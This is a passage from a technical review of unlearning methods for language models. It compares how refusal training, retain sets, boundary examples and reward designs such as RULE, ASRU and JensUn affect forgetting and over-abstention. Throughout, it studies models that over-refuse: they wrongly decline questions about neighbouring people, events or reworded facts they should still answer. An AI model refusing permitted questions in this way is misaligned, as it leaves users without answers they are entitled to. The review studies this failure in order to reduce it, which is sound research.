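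The experiment also can't show whether refusals follow links or professions, because the test mixed the neighbor types and the team reported one utility score for all of them. It doesn't test similar wording either, because the forget and retained questions had an average edit similarity of about 0.4, the threshold Chang and Lee use for different wording.

DPO avoided the collapse seen in other experiments. Its utility of 0.76 to 0.79 is a harmonic mean that includes ROUGE, so the model can't have refused most of the test questions. Bushipaka and colleagues used LoRA and many more questions to retain than to forget, both of which could have helped. They had also fine-tuned the model on the test questions before unlearning, which may have made those answers unusually easy to keep.

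### The order of the training examples

Bushipaka and colleagues also compared ways of pairing forget questions with retained ones, including TOFU's one-to-one pairing. Another, *cyclic sampling*, goes through every retained question in each pass and repeats the forget questions as needed. Their own method, *Modular Entity-Level Unlearning* (MELU), does the same but pairs a question about Varchi only with retained questions about Varchi's neighbors. It pairs general-knowledge questions with forget questions at random.

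With DPO, one-to-one pairing raised forget efficacy from 0.30 to only 0.32–0.36, with utility at 0.71–0.73. Cyclic sampling reached an efficacy of 0.70 with utility at 0.80, and MELU reached 0.82 with utility at 0.79. The team concludes that one-to-one pairing is inefficient.

The amount of training can explain most of that difference. Four passes of one-to-one pairing use 392 pairs, while four passes through all 1,801 retained questions use 7,204. One-to-one pairing evidently works if training lasts long enough, since random pairing with DPO reached a forget efficacy of 0.79 and a utility of 0.78 after 100 passes, or 9,800 pairs.

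Cyclic sampling and MELU use the same number of pairs, so comparing them better isolates the effect of order. Under DPO, MELU improved forget efficacy by 12 percentage points with almost no loss of utility. The method may help because each update contrasts a question the model should refuse with a related one it should answer. The team suggests that related pairs make the training signal less erratic, but does not establish the cause.

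For gradient difference, MELU lowered forget efficacy from 0.97 to 0.89 and raised utility from 0.65 to 0.70. NPO's scores barely changed. For DPO, the relevant method for refusals, forgetting improved and retained knowledge stayed the same. This doesn't show that a different order reduces over-abstention, since utility was already high with cyclic sampling.

### Linked people or generic text

Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *OPT-OUT*, used three conditions to choose neighbors of a real person. The neighbor must be a person, the neighbor's and target's Wikipedia pages must link to and mention each other, and the neighbor's page must rank among the ten most viewed candidates over the past three years. For 20 targets, this gave 144 different neighbors and about 91,000 retained questions.

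Mutual links are easy to check, but they leave out some obvious neighbors. Bushipaka and colleagues point out that Varchi's page links to Florence's, which doesn't link back. A retain set that requires mutual links would therefore contain no questions about Florence, and the requirement that neighbors be people would exclude the city anyway.

Choi and colleagues tested refusal fine-tuning on Llama 3.1, forgetting one target at a time. They measured *retain quality*, a harmonic mean of scores on neighbors and general questions, multiplied by 100. Fine-tuning lowered it from 51.2 to 3.5 without retain data, but only to 46.1 when training included neighbors and general instructions. The model also forgot less with the retain data. Its *forget quality*, a similar score for forgetting, was 71.9, compared with 84.3 without that data.

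The recovery is much larger than in Chang and Lee's refusal experiments, although both studies used ordinary training on retained answers. Choi and colleagues had far more retained questions, plus 50,000 general instruction examples, while Chang and Lee used at most 212 questions. The amount and variety of retain data may therefore matter as much as the type of neighbor. The targets and the strength of training also differed, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

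Choi and colleagues tested the value of neighbors by removing them and keeping only the general instructions. Forgetting stayed about the same, but retain quality was much worse. This result is an average over five methods, including gradient ascent and NPO as well as refusal fine-tuning and DPO, so it supports adding neighbors in general but doesn't show how much they reduce refusals.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) measured a smaller benefit, using only gradient ascent. The researchers had Llama 2 recall subjects connected to the person to be forgotten and write questions about them. For Taylor Swift, the answer to one question is Ed Sheeran. They used either these questions or generic Wikipedia text as retain data, and averaged the results over eight people from RWKU.

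The score on neighbors was 0.6895 before unlearning. It fell to 0.5644 with generic text and to 0.5835 with matched neighbors, so the matched data prevented about 15% of the drop. With a retain loss that kept output probabilities near the original ones, the score was 0.6030 with generic text and 0.6157 with matched neighbors. Forgetting was slightly weaker with matched neighbors in both cases, which could explain a little of the improvement.

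The team didn't train any refusal models, so we can't use these figures to predict how much refusal fine-tuning would benefit. Matched questions could help the model learn when to refuse, but the weakness that Yuan and colleagues found in ordinary retain losses would remain.

### Forget questions the model never knew

The forget set can also contain questions about facts the model never learned, because people who ask a company to remove their data can't see what its model knows. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of including such questions, using gradient ascent on TOFU.

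The team chose 20 authors and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five. The model learned two of the groups during fine-tuning but never saw the third. In one run, the team made it forget only one of the groups it had learned. In a second run, they added the never-learned group to the request to forget.

After 60 updates, the average answer probability for retained authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658 in the first run and to 0.412 in the second. According to a gradient-based calculation, most of the damage to retained answers in the second run came from the never-learned questions. The model had no specific memory of these answers to remove, so the updates disturbed knowledge shared across authors.

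The effect on the model's replies was smaller. ROUGE on retained authors ended at 0.640 without the never-learned questions and 0.609 with them. Adding those questions also doubled the size of the forget set. To separate the effect of size from the effect of the model's lack of knowledge, the team would have needed another run with the same number of extra questions that the model did know.

The first run also tested whether forgetting spreads to other facts about the same person. Gradient ascent damaged an author's other facts about as much as it damaged facts about anyone else. ROUGE fell to 0.424 on the facts the model was told to forget, but only to 0.631 on other facts about the same authors, compared with 0.640 for authors outside the request. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, also studied gradient ascent and NPO, and found that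 damage tracked overlap in the model's internal representations rather than obvious similarity in topic or wording.

These findings carry over to refusals only weakly. The refusal loss doesn't contain the true answer, so a never-learned fact need not cause the same disturbance. When Kim and colleagues trained refusals on TOFU without a retain loss, ROUGE stayed below 0.07 on retained authors, real authors and world facts with every forget set. One of these was the benchmark's own forget set, which contained only facts the model had learned, so never-learned questions can't explain the collapse. Any additional harm they cause might not show up in scores this close to zero.

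Their refusal experiments on real people give another hint about the role of the question. For each of ten people from RWKU, they trained Llama 2 on one of two sets of questions about that person. RWKU's method produced open-ended questions, such as how Donald Trump's business background influenced his political decisions. Their own method produced short factual questions, such as which university he attended, and RWKU's test questions are also of this kind.

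| Refusal training data | Forget questions (ROUGE) | Neighbor questions (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 0.523 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| Short factual questions | 0.368 | 0.488 |

Refusals learned from open-ended questions apparently didn't carry over to short questions about the same person. Training on short questions made the model forget more, with modest harm to neighboring knowledge. This is consistent with refusals following the form of a question or the kind of fact requested, but the training sets also differed in content. In Jin and colleagues' stronger results with Llama 3, training on long questions taught the model to refuse most short ones about the target, so refusals can spread across question forms.

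## 2025 to 2026: training on near-identical questions that should be answered

Chang and Lee found that performance dropped most on questions worded like the forget questions, but that adding such questions to an ordinary retain loss did little to stop refusals. Later methods still train on similar questions but change how the model learns from them. These questions, called *boundary examples*, are almost identical to a forget question but ask about something the model should still answer.

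*RULE*, released in June 2025, makes boundary examples by swapping one famous person for another. It prompts GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite a forget question so that it is about a different well-known person. The new question must be accurate and similar to the original in style, structure and length. For example, a question about Stephen King's first published novel might become one about J. K. Rowling's. The two questions differ in little except the name, so the model being trained has to use the name to decide whether to refuse.

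### Two stages of training

The first stage fine-tunes the model to refuse about 300 questions on each person, and includes no questions it should still answer. The refusals are TOFU's, except that GPT-4o-mini rewrote them to name the person. For example, "I'm not certain about that" became "I'm not certain about Stephen King".

Stage two uses reinforcement learning on both forget questions and boundary examples. The model writes several replies to each question, and a program gives each reply a score, called the *reward*. The main version uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which makes replies more likely if their reward is above the average for the same question and less likely if it is below. A penalty keeps the model close to its state at the end of stage one.

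Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already sometimes produces, and Llama 3 rarely refuses such questions by itself, so stage one comes first. When the team skipped it, the forget score on RWKU fell only from 76.9 to 71.4, compared with 27.7 for the full method. The team also tried drawing out the first refusals with an instruction in the prompt. This worked less well than the full method on both measures. The forget score fell only to 44.2, and the score on neighbors was 65.5, compared with 73.7 for the full method.

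### Scoring replies by hand

The reward uses a separate formula for each side of the boundary. Each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Forget question: reward = 0.5 × [reply is a refusal] + 0.5 × [reply names the target]

Boundary example: reward = 0.5 × [reply is not a refusal] + 0.5 × [ROUGE-L with a reference answer is above a threshold]

The table shows how the formulas would score six possible replies to the questions about a first novel. The fifth row applies if the wrong answer shares too few words with the reference to pass the threshold.

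| Question about | Reply | First half | Second half | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | I'm not familiar with Stephen King. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| King | I'm not sure about that. | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| King | Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*. | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rowling | J. K. Rowling's first novel was *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Rowling | Her first book was *The Casual Vacancy*. | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
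| Rowling | I'm not familiar with J. K. Rowling. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reply that gives away the answer about King earns as much as a plain "I'm not sure", because it contains his name. This is a flaw for forgetting, but it helps the retained questions, because a model earns more in total for answering both questions correctly (1.5) than for refusing both by name (1.0). To earn 2.0, it must refuse the question about King by name and answer the other correctly.

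On boundary examples, a wrong answer also earns a higher reward than a refusal. Suppose the model replies to the Rowling question four times, once correctly, once wrongly and twice with a refusal. The rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts their average, 0.375, and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Training then makes the wrong answer slightly more likely, along with the right one. This would be a problem for questions the model could never answer, because "I don't know" is the better reply to those. The steps for building the boundary examples don't include checking whether Llama 3 knew the answers.

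If all four replies are refusals, their rewards are equal, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The AP loss, by contrast, lowers the probability of a refusal whatever the model currently replies.

The program recognizes refusals by matching phrases such as "don't know" and "not familiar". The team found that its results matched human judgment in over 95% of sampled cases, but some of the phrases are broad enough to match correct answers. The list includes "must find" to catch replies such as "I must find that out", so a correct answer that says Harry must find the Horcruxes would count as a refusal.

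### Stronger forgetting with little further spread

The team tested the method on Llama 3 with RWKU's questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences about famous people and their neighbors. The table gives ROUGE-L recall multiplied by 100. The overall forget score also covers a third type of prompt designed to get around refusals.

| Model | Forget questions | Forget blanks | Forget overall | Neighbor questions | Neighbor blanks | Neighbors overall |
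|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 | 82.0 | 93.1 | 87.6 |
| After stage one | 43.0 | 77.1 | 57.1 | 71.6 | 83.2 | 77.4 |
| After stage two | 16.8 | 28.0 | 27.7 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 73.7 |

In stage one, the score on forget questions fell by 27.3 points and the score on neighbor questions by 10.4. In stage two, which included boundary examples in the training, the forget score fell by another 26.2 points but the neighbor score by only 0.3. The model learned to refuse far more questions about the target with almost no further loss on neighbor questions, but it did not recover the 10.4 points it had lost on them in stage one.

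Several things could explain the lack of recovery. If the model always refused a question after stage one, GRPO had no better reply to reinforce. The boundary examples are also all about people, while many of RWKU's neighbors are films or companies. Or the average may have stayed stable because some refusals turned into correct answers while other answers became wrong, which the half point for any non-refusal would encourage. The team didn't publish refusal rates for neighbors, so the scores aren't enough to tell.

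The model's score on neighbor blanks did fall another 7 points in stage two. The team had also turned some forget questions into incomplete sentences for this stage, and the score on forget blanks dropped from 77.1 to 28.0. Training the model to refuse questions in a new format seems to carry some risk for neighbor questions in that format, even with boundary examples.

The nearest comparison without boundary examples is RWKU's own refusal fine-tuning, which also had no retain loss. It lowered Llama 3's score on forget questions to a similar level, 13.4, but the model lost 47% of its original score on neighbor questions, compared with 13% under *RULE*. Much of that difference probably comes from the second stage, although the two experiments also differed in their refusals and training settings.

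The choice of algorithm also mattered. PPO, an older algorithm, gave almost the same results as GRPO. With Reinforce++, the forget score fell further, to 22.6, but the overall neighbor score also dropped, to 64.2. All three runs used the same boundary examples and reward, so good examples don't guarantee a particular level of protection.

General abilities did not decline. The score on trivia questions went from 53.7 to 54.8, and the measure of varied wording, which had dropped sharply after refusal fine-tuning in the original RWKU experiment, rose slightly from 704.6 to 711.8. The score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 36.4 to 50.5, which the team suggests happened because the model had become more likely to admit ignorance. AP training of all the weights had lowered this score.

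The team compared its method with gradient ascent, NPO and a simplified version of NPO, each with and without a retain loss. All nine models kept more neighbor knowledge than the GRPO model, with overall scores from 75.1 to 81.4, but they also forgot much less. The baselines did not include the AP loss or refusal fine-tuning with any retain loss. We therefore can't tell whether the improvement over plain refusal training required boundary examples and rewards, or a supervised loss such as AP would have done as well.

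The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, which scored 70.6 on neighbor questions and 67.2 on neighbor blanks after stage two. Its published scores before unlearning and after stage one are identical to Llama 3's. They were probably copied from the first experiment, so they can't show how much Llama 3.1 lost.

### Questions that stay hard

A year later, in *Replay What Matters*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at which questions the model was slow to learn in stage two. The model soon earned high rewards on some questions but kept earning low rewards on others. Many of the low-reward questions were close to the line between what it should forget and what it should retain.

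Their examples come from a benchmark in which the model must forget the Harry Potter books but keep some related knowledge. In two of the hard questions, the model should refuse to say how long Snape has taught at Hogwarts but should name the dragon that Hagrid kept illegally. No name or wording separates the questions it should refuse from those it should answer, so the model may have to learn many such cases one by one.

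The remedy is to save, early in training, groups of replies with an average reward below 0.4 and train on them again later. On the Harry Potter benchmark, this raised the retained score from 46.3 to 56.2. Saving replies at random instead left it at 46.3, so the benefit came from choosing the hard cases.

However, the size of the gain depends on which baseline we trust. *RULE* reports a score of 55.6 for the same method on this benchmark, slightly above the original model's 55.2. Pang and colleagues got only 46.3 when they ran it, and their improvement brings the score back to about 55.6. The nine-point gap between two runs of one method is a reason to be careful with small differences elsewhere.

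On RWKU, replay raised the overall neighbor score only from 73.7 to 74.1. The score on fill-in-the-blank neighbor prompts rose by 3.3 points, but the score on neighbor questions fell from 71.3 to 68.8. The forget score, where lower is better, fell from 27.7 to 24.2.

Pang and colleagues also tried both methods on TOFU with two authors to forget. Utility was 0.624 before unlearning, 0.615 after the original method and 0.608 with replay. Ordinary refusal fine-tuning scored 0.632, so at this size it caused no loss of utility that boundary examples could prevent. They did not run the harder test with ten authors, where ordinary refusal training collapsed.

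### What happens without the boundary examples

To measure how much the boundary examples contributed, *RULE* replaced them with questions from other people's forget sets. The overall neighbor score fell from 73.7 to 23.6, while the forget score improved from 27.7 to 19.9. The paper concludes that without a clear boundary, the model ends up refusing everything.

The experiment keeps both stages and the GRPO algorithm and changes only the second group of questions. The team describes the replacements as "unrelated rejection targets" in one place, but as questions about someone the model should still know in another.

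Under the first description, the model may have earned rewards only for refusing. A collapse would then be unsurprising, and would show only that stage two needs some questions that the model should answer, not that they must closely resemble the forget questions. Under the second description, the experiment compares near-identical questions with looser ones, which is the comparison a developer would want. The result is then hard to explain, because questions about another celebrity are still fairly close to the forget questions, and the model would still have earned rewards for answering them.

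It's also possible that, without the boundary examples, the model produced broken text rather than refusals, in which case 23.6 doesn't measure over-abstention. The team had another language model rate replies to forget questions from 1 to 5 for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness. The combined score, out of 100, fell from 89.1 to 25.4 without the boundary examples. If the figures are the ratings rescaled, the lowest possible score is 20. Fluent refusals should score much higher than 25.4, and the stage-one model, which refused often, scored 73.4.

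Reinforcement learning without boundary examples doesn't always end in collapse. Balbastre and colleagues rewarded models for refusing and trained them only on questions about the person to be forgotten. The models' neighbor score on RWKU fell by a median of 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three other rewards, which didn't require refusals, lowered the score by 0.057 to 0.100. Rewarding refusals lowered it the most, but by far less than refusing every question would have. The team used LoRA and first trained the model to give general answers that left out the target, and either choice may have limited the spread.

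### Removing them cleanly in an image-and-text model

Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer ablation in *ASRU*. They adapted the two-stage approach to models that read images as well as text, using a benchmark of 500 fictional people with pictures and 153 real celebrities. They first taught the fictional profiles to Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, and then made the models forget 5% of them.

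Their first stage changes the model's internal activations instead of training it on written refusals. The team averaged the activations for the forget questions and, separately, for questions about computer-generated faces that the model had never seen, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction toward not knowing. They adjusted one weight matrix so that activations for forget questions moved in this direction while those for retained questions stayed where they were. This stage alone barely changed the replies. In the 8-billion-parameter model, ROUGE-L on the forget set fell from 0.600 to 0.577.

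For the second stage, Guang and colleagues used retain-set inputs similar to those in the forget set as boundary examples. These made up 27.3% of the retained data. As in *RULE*, the training uses GRPO and the same list of refusal phrases, but the rewards are stricter.

| Reply | Reward on a forget question | Reward on a boundary example |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the true answer | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses | 1 | 0 |
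| Partly overlaps with the true answer | 0.5 if ROUGE-L is between 0 and 0.4 | 0.5 if ROUGE-L is above 0.6 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Revealing the answer to a forget question now earns nothing, and most wrong answers to boundary questions earn 0.1 rather than 0.5. A wrong date in an otherwise matching sentence could still earn 0.5. The program adds the rewards for one forget question and one boundary question. Refusing both earns 1 and answering both correctly also earns 1, so the reward no longer favors answering everything over refusing everything. Refusing only the forget question earns 2.

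The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, including runs where the team replaced some or all boundary examples with samples unrelated to the task.

| Examples alongside the forget questions | Forget set | Retained fictional people | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Boundary examples | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Half boundary, half unrelated | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
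| All unrelated | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

When trained without boundary examples, the model scored the same on the people it should remember as on those it should forget. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the people it should remember was 29%, compared with 54% when it was trained with boundary examples. In this case the cause does look like over-abstention, because the model also became better at refusing. Another language model rated its replies to forget questions for how well they refused and how little they revealed, and the average was 4.18 out of 5 without boundary examples and 3.01 with them.

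Training on unrelated examples protected retained knowledge little better than training on none. This supports the idea that boundary examples have to be close to the forget questions, because the model could learn to answer unrelated questions without learning where the refusals should end. But Guang and colleagues don't describe the unrelated examples in detail. If those examples also differed from the forget questions in format, the model could have used the format to tell the two apart.

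The boundary examples come from the retain set, so some of the protection for fictional people may reflect direct training on the test questions. That can't explain the scores on real celebrities, who were not in the retain set. A more serious limitation is that the model trained with boundary examples forgot less, with a forget score of 0.40 against 0.23 without them. Stopping the run without boundary examples earlier might have preserved more of the knowledge the model should keep.

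The protection lasted as the forget set grew. After the model had forgotten 10% of the profiles, its score on the retained ones was 0.559, compared with 0.570 before unlearning. At 15%, it was 0.548, compared with 0.572 before unlearning. Guang and colleagues also tried putting a forget question and a retained question into one prompt instead of two separate ones. At 15%, this variant forgot slightly more, but its retained score fell to 0.448.

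### Contrastive pairs and a prompted teacher

In *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (April 2026), Zhong, Liu and Zhu set the boundary of what to forget around a whole subject instead of a person. They asked a language model for concepts that are close to the forget topic but outside it. For building cyberweapons, one such concept is general principles of computer security. They then added *contrastive anchor pairs* to the training data, each with one example from the forget topic and one from a nearby concept outside it.

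They also rewrote all the training material as questions and answers. Forget data often consists of long passages while retained data consists of short questions, and a model could use that difference to tell the two apart. The weight updates for forgetting and for protecting neighbors pointed in nearly unrelated directions when the formats were mixed, but became much more similar when all the data shared one format.

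The training copies the behavior of a *teacher*, a frozen model that has an instruction in its prompt about what to refuse and what to answer. The model in training, called the *student*, sees the question without the instruction and learns to give the same replies. The loss compares the scores that the two models assign to possible next tokens before these become probabilities:

L = Σ d(student, teacher) over the teacher's top K tokens + α × Σ d(student, teacher) over the student's top K tokens

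Here d is a distance that equals the difference between two scores minus 0.5 when they are more than 1 apart, and α weights the second sum. Suppose K is 1 and the right answer to a retained question begins with "Newt". The teacher scores "Newt" at 12 and "I'm" at 4, while the student scores them at 10 and 11 and is about to refuse. Training on the first sum, which is 1.5, raises the student's score for "Newt", and training on the second, which is 6.5, lowers its score for "I'm". Zhong and colleagues included the second sum mainly to suppress forgotten knowledge, but on a retained question it would directly counter an unwanted refusal, much as the AP loss does.

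The neighbor test used multiple-choice questions with an option such as "I do not know", so the model could refuse. The refusal fine-tuning baseline was also trained on correct answers to neighbor and general questions. Forget and general scores are ROUGE multiplied by 100, and neighbor scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Topic | Model | Forget | Neighbors | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
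| Harry Potter | Before unlearning | 32.1 | 57.3 | 84.3 |
| Harry Potter | Refusal fine-tuning | 0.3 | 50.7 | 49.6 |
| Harry Potter | Contrastive pairs with teacher | 2.7 | 58.5 | 78.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Before unlearning | 68.5 | 96.3 | 88.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Refusal fine-tuning | 34.2 | 95.3 | 87.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Contrastive pairs with teacher | 8.1 | 88.8 | 89.1 |

On Harry Potter, the new method kept all of the neighbor accuracy and most of the general knowledge, while refusal fine-tuning lost over 40% of its general score. On cybersecurity, refusal fine-tuning did better on neighbors instead, losing 1 point compared with 7.5 for the new method. But it removed only half of the forget score there, so it was also less likely to harm neighbors.

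None of these results shows what the contrastive pairs contributed. In their ablation, Zhong and colleagues kept the pairs and changed only the loss. Neighbor accuracy on Harry Potter was 58.5% with their own way of copying the teacher, and 57.6% and 56.3% with two others. The differences are small, and a run without the pairs would have been more useful.

Instructions alone can greatly affect neighbor accuracy. With no change to its weights, the original model's neighbor accuracy on Harry Potter fell from 58.5% when the team gave it only the instruction that applied to each question to 26.8% when they put all the instructions into one prompt. Jin and colleagues had seen a similar spread when they told Llama 3 to forget one person. A developer who uses a prompted teacher should therefore check its refusals before training the student, because the student will learn them too.

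### Neighbors from a knowledge graph

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) wanted a model to forget a single fact but keep other facts about the same subject. They chose neighboring questions from a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between things. For example, a link labeled "won" connects Albert Einstein to the Nobel Prize. For each fact, their method picks as anchors the ten surrounding facts in the graph that are closest to it in meaning.

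The loss is

L = NPO loss on the forgotten fact + λ × Σ w × (−log p(true answer)) over the anchors

where w is the weight of each anchor and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The method has no refusal target, and the unlearned models never refused in the tests. The results can therefore show whether nearby questions protect knowledge in general, but they can't show whether such questions hold back refusals. The anchor term is also an ordinary retain loss, so with refusal targets it would probably have the weakness that Yuan and colleagues described.

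Dahal and colleagues tested whether models retained other facts about the same subject that have no short path in the graph to the forgotten one. For example, a model that forgets Einstein's prize should still know that he was born in Germany. These are the ROUGE-L scores for two models trained on direct questions. Forgetting is 1 minus ROUGE-L on the forgotten facts.

| Method | Llama 3: forgetting | Llama 3: retained facts | Mistral 7B: forgetting | Mistral 7B: retained facts |
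|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.728 | 0.253 | 0.653 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.938 | 0.992 | 0.717 |
| NPO with anchors | 1.000 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 0.839 |

With Mistral, both methods produced almost equal forgetting, and the anchors raised the retained score by 0.12. With Llama 3, the anchored model retained much less than the plain NPO model but also forgot much more, so the comparison is weak evidence about the anchors' effect. Several scores are higher than before unlearning. Training is very unlikely to have added knowledge of these facts, so the replies had probably become closer in form to the reference answers.

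To test whether the anchors need to be close, the team replaced up to 80% of them with facts about random subjects. The retained score stayed about the same, at 0.882 with clean anchors and 0.894 with the most corrupted set. But forgetting in these runs was only 0.062 to 0.088, about the level of a model before unlearning. The training had removed almost nothing, so there was little damage for any anchors to prevent. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the ablation by Guang and colleagues, in which unrelated examples gave almost no protection.

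Dahal and colleagues also ran their method on RWKU, but drew the retained examples from general tests of reasoning, trivia and writing instead of from neighboring facts. The model's score on neighbor questions fell from 85.3 to 64.9, compared with 74.1 after refusal fine-tuning with LoRA. Stronger forgetting can't explain the larger drop, because the model forgot less than it did with refusal fine-tuning, scoring 58.8 on forget questions compared with 49.6. The general examples evidently gave neighboring facts little protection under this method, though the team didn't repeat the run with neighboring facts as the retained examples for comparison.

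## 2025 to 2026: counting refusals on reworded and combined questions

Most of the tests described so far scored the wording or accuracy of replies, which can't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer. Researchers also usually asked each retained question once, by itself. But users phrase a question in many ways, and they may ask about a forgotten person and a remembered one in the same message. In 2025, researchers began to count refusals on retained questions directly and to vary how they asked those questions.

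### A gentler push toward "No idea"

*Unlearning That Lasts*, released in September 2025, proposes a refusal method called JensUn. It trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the true answer. Ordinary refusal fine-tuning uses the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the next token in the refusal. JensUn instead uses the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

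JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Here P gives the model's probabilities for the next token, Q puts all the probability on the token the developer wants, and M is the average of P and Q. KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log(P / M) over all possible tokens. The divergence is at most log 2, or about 0.69. If the wanted token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the ordinary loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the JensUn loss rises only from 0.67 to 0.69.

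This bound changes the point at which the model is pushed hardest to refuse. The team derived that the total size of the push on the model's token scores is 2(1 − p) for the ordinary loss and p(1 − p) log((1 + p) / p) for JensUn.

| Probability of the refusal token | Push from ordinary loss | Push from JensUn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The ordinary loss pushes hardest at the start of training, before the retain loss can counter it. JensUn's initial push is about 40 times weaker. Its retain loss is the same divergence, measured between the model's current and original outputs on retained questions, so the two losses stay closer in strength. The balance between them probably matters more than the weak initial push, because the optimizer rescales its steps and a small push doesn't guarantee a small change to the model.

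Retained knowledge still dipped before it recovered, as in TOFU's zig-zag. The retain loss rose over the first 50 updates and did not settle until around update 175, when accuracy on retained questions was back at its original level. The model had stopped giving the answers it was meant to forget by update 100, but ending training then would have preserved less of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

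### Less prominent facts and their neighbors

The team built a dataset of real but little-known facts about five historical events: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, the Battle of Talas in Central Asia, and the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain. The dataset has 100 questions the model should forget and 500 it should retain. The answers are short names, dates and places that a model is unlikely to guess.

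The retained questions are about related events, which for the Challenger disaster include Apollo 11 and the Sputnik program. The team gave a language model the forget questions and asked for new ones in a similar style about the related event. This makes the retained questions much like the boundary examples in *RULE*. Training used 400 of them, each with five rewordings. The other 100 are about events left out of training, such as Apollo 17 and the Mir space station.

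The team compared JensUn with the ordinary refusal loss, using the same "No idea" target and a retain loss that keeps outputs near the original ones. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters answered 60.1% of those 100 held-out questions correctly before unlearning, 51.3% after training with the ordinary loss and 56.0% after JensUn. Both unlearned models had forgotten almost everything they were supposed to forget. The ordinary loss preserved 85% of the original accuracy, whereas models trained with similar losses had collapsed on TOFU with ten authors. Closely matched retained questions may have prevented much of the damage even without JensUn's loss, which reduced it further.

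The choice of loss mattered more when the team trained for longer without rewordings. On the retained questions used in training, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 22.1% with the ordinary loss but only to 49.2% with JensUn. Refusals may not explain all of this gap, because the model trained with the ordinary loss also tended to repeat single tokens.

JensUn protected neighbors less well when its retain data resembled the test less. In an experiment on ten of RWKU's famous people, the retain data were passages about ten other people, and the test questions were about the targets' neighbors. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 42.4% on those questions and from 59.6% to 40.8% on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The experiment used a different model, Phi-3 Mini, so the retain data may not be the only reason for the larger drop.

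### Four thousand replies

To see whether "No idea" had spread, the team asked the JensUn model each of the 400 retained training questions in its original form and in nine new wordings. Refusals made up 3.4% of the 4,000 replies. Another 0.8% were broken replies that repeated words from the refusal. No reply consisted only of "No idea".

The combined rate of refusals and broken replies varied by subject:

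| Retained questions about | Refusals and broken replies |
|---|---|
| Space missions | 0.5% |
| Eruptions and earthquakes | 0.9% |
| Subjects close to the Salem witch trials | 2.8% |
| Subjects close to the Cod Wars | 9.0% |

For 88.2% of the questions, the model didn't refuse any of the ten wordings. It refused at least one wording of the other 47 or so. If all 168 refusals and broken replies came from these questions, the model failed on an average of three or four of the ten wordings of each. Whether it refuses one of these questions depends partly on how the user phrases it. A tester who asked each question once would expect a refusal or broken reply on about 4% of them, although the model refused nearly 12% in at least one wording.

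These questions were part of the retain data, so the count covers only new wordings of facts the model had practiced answering. The model could refuse questions about other facts more often. In the longer run without rewordings, JensUn lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on the 400 training questions and by 9.7 points on the 100 held-out ones. When training included rewordings, accuracy on the held-out questions fell by 4.1 points. The team counted refusals only on the training questions, so some of the accuracy lost on the held-out questions could come from wrong answers rather than refusals.

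Some of the refusals may also be appropriate. The original model answered only about half of the 400 questions correctly, and the count includes refusals on the questions it got wrong. If Llama knew less about the subjects around the Cod Wars, a higher refusal rate on those subjects would be partly justified.

### Same form, same word or same subject

Chang and Lee compared neighbors with similar wording to neighbors with a related subject, but they replaced names with placeholders before measuring similarity, so their test couldn't show whether a model overreacts to a name itself. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the form of a question and its names separately. Their benchmark, SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), was released in July 2026. Several of them had also worked on JensUn.

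SUITE has four topics to forget: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. One forget question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The benchmark surrounds such questions with several kinds of retained question:

- **Same form**, with an unrelated subject, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 meters.
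- **Shared word**, with an unrelated meaning, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean.
- **Related subjects**, in 16 tiers of decreasing closeness. Tier 0 is about the same thing or person but outside the forgotten topic, such as the year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight. Higher tiers move on to other shuttles, other missions and more distant subjects.
- **General knowledge**, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

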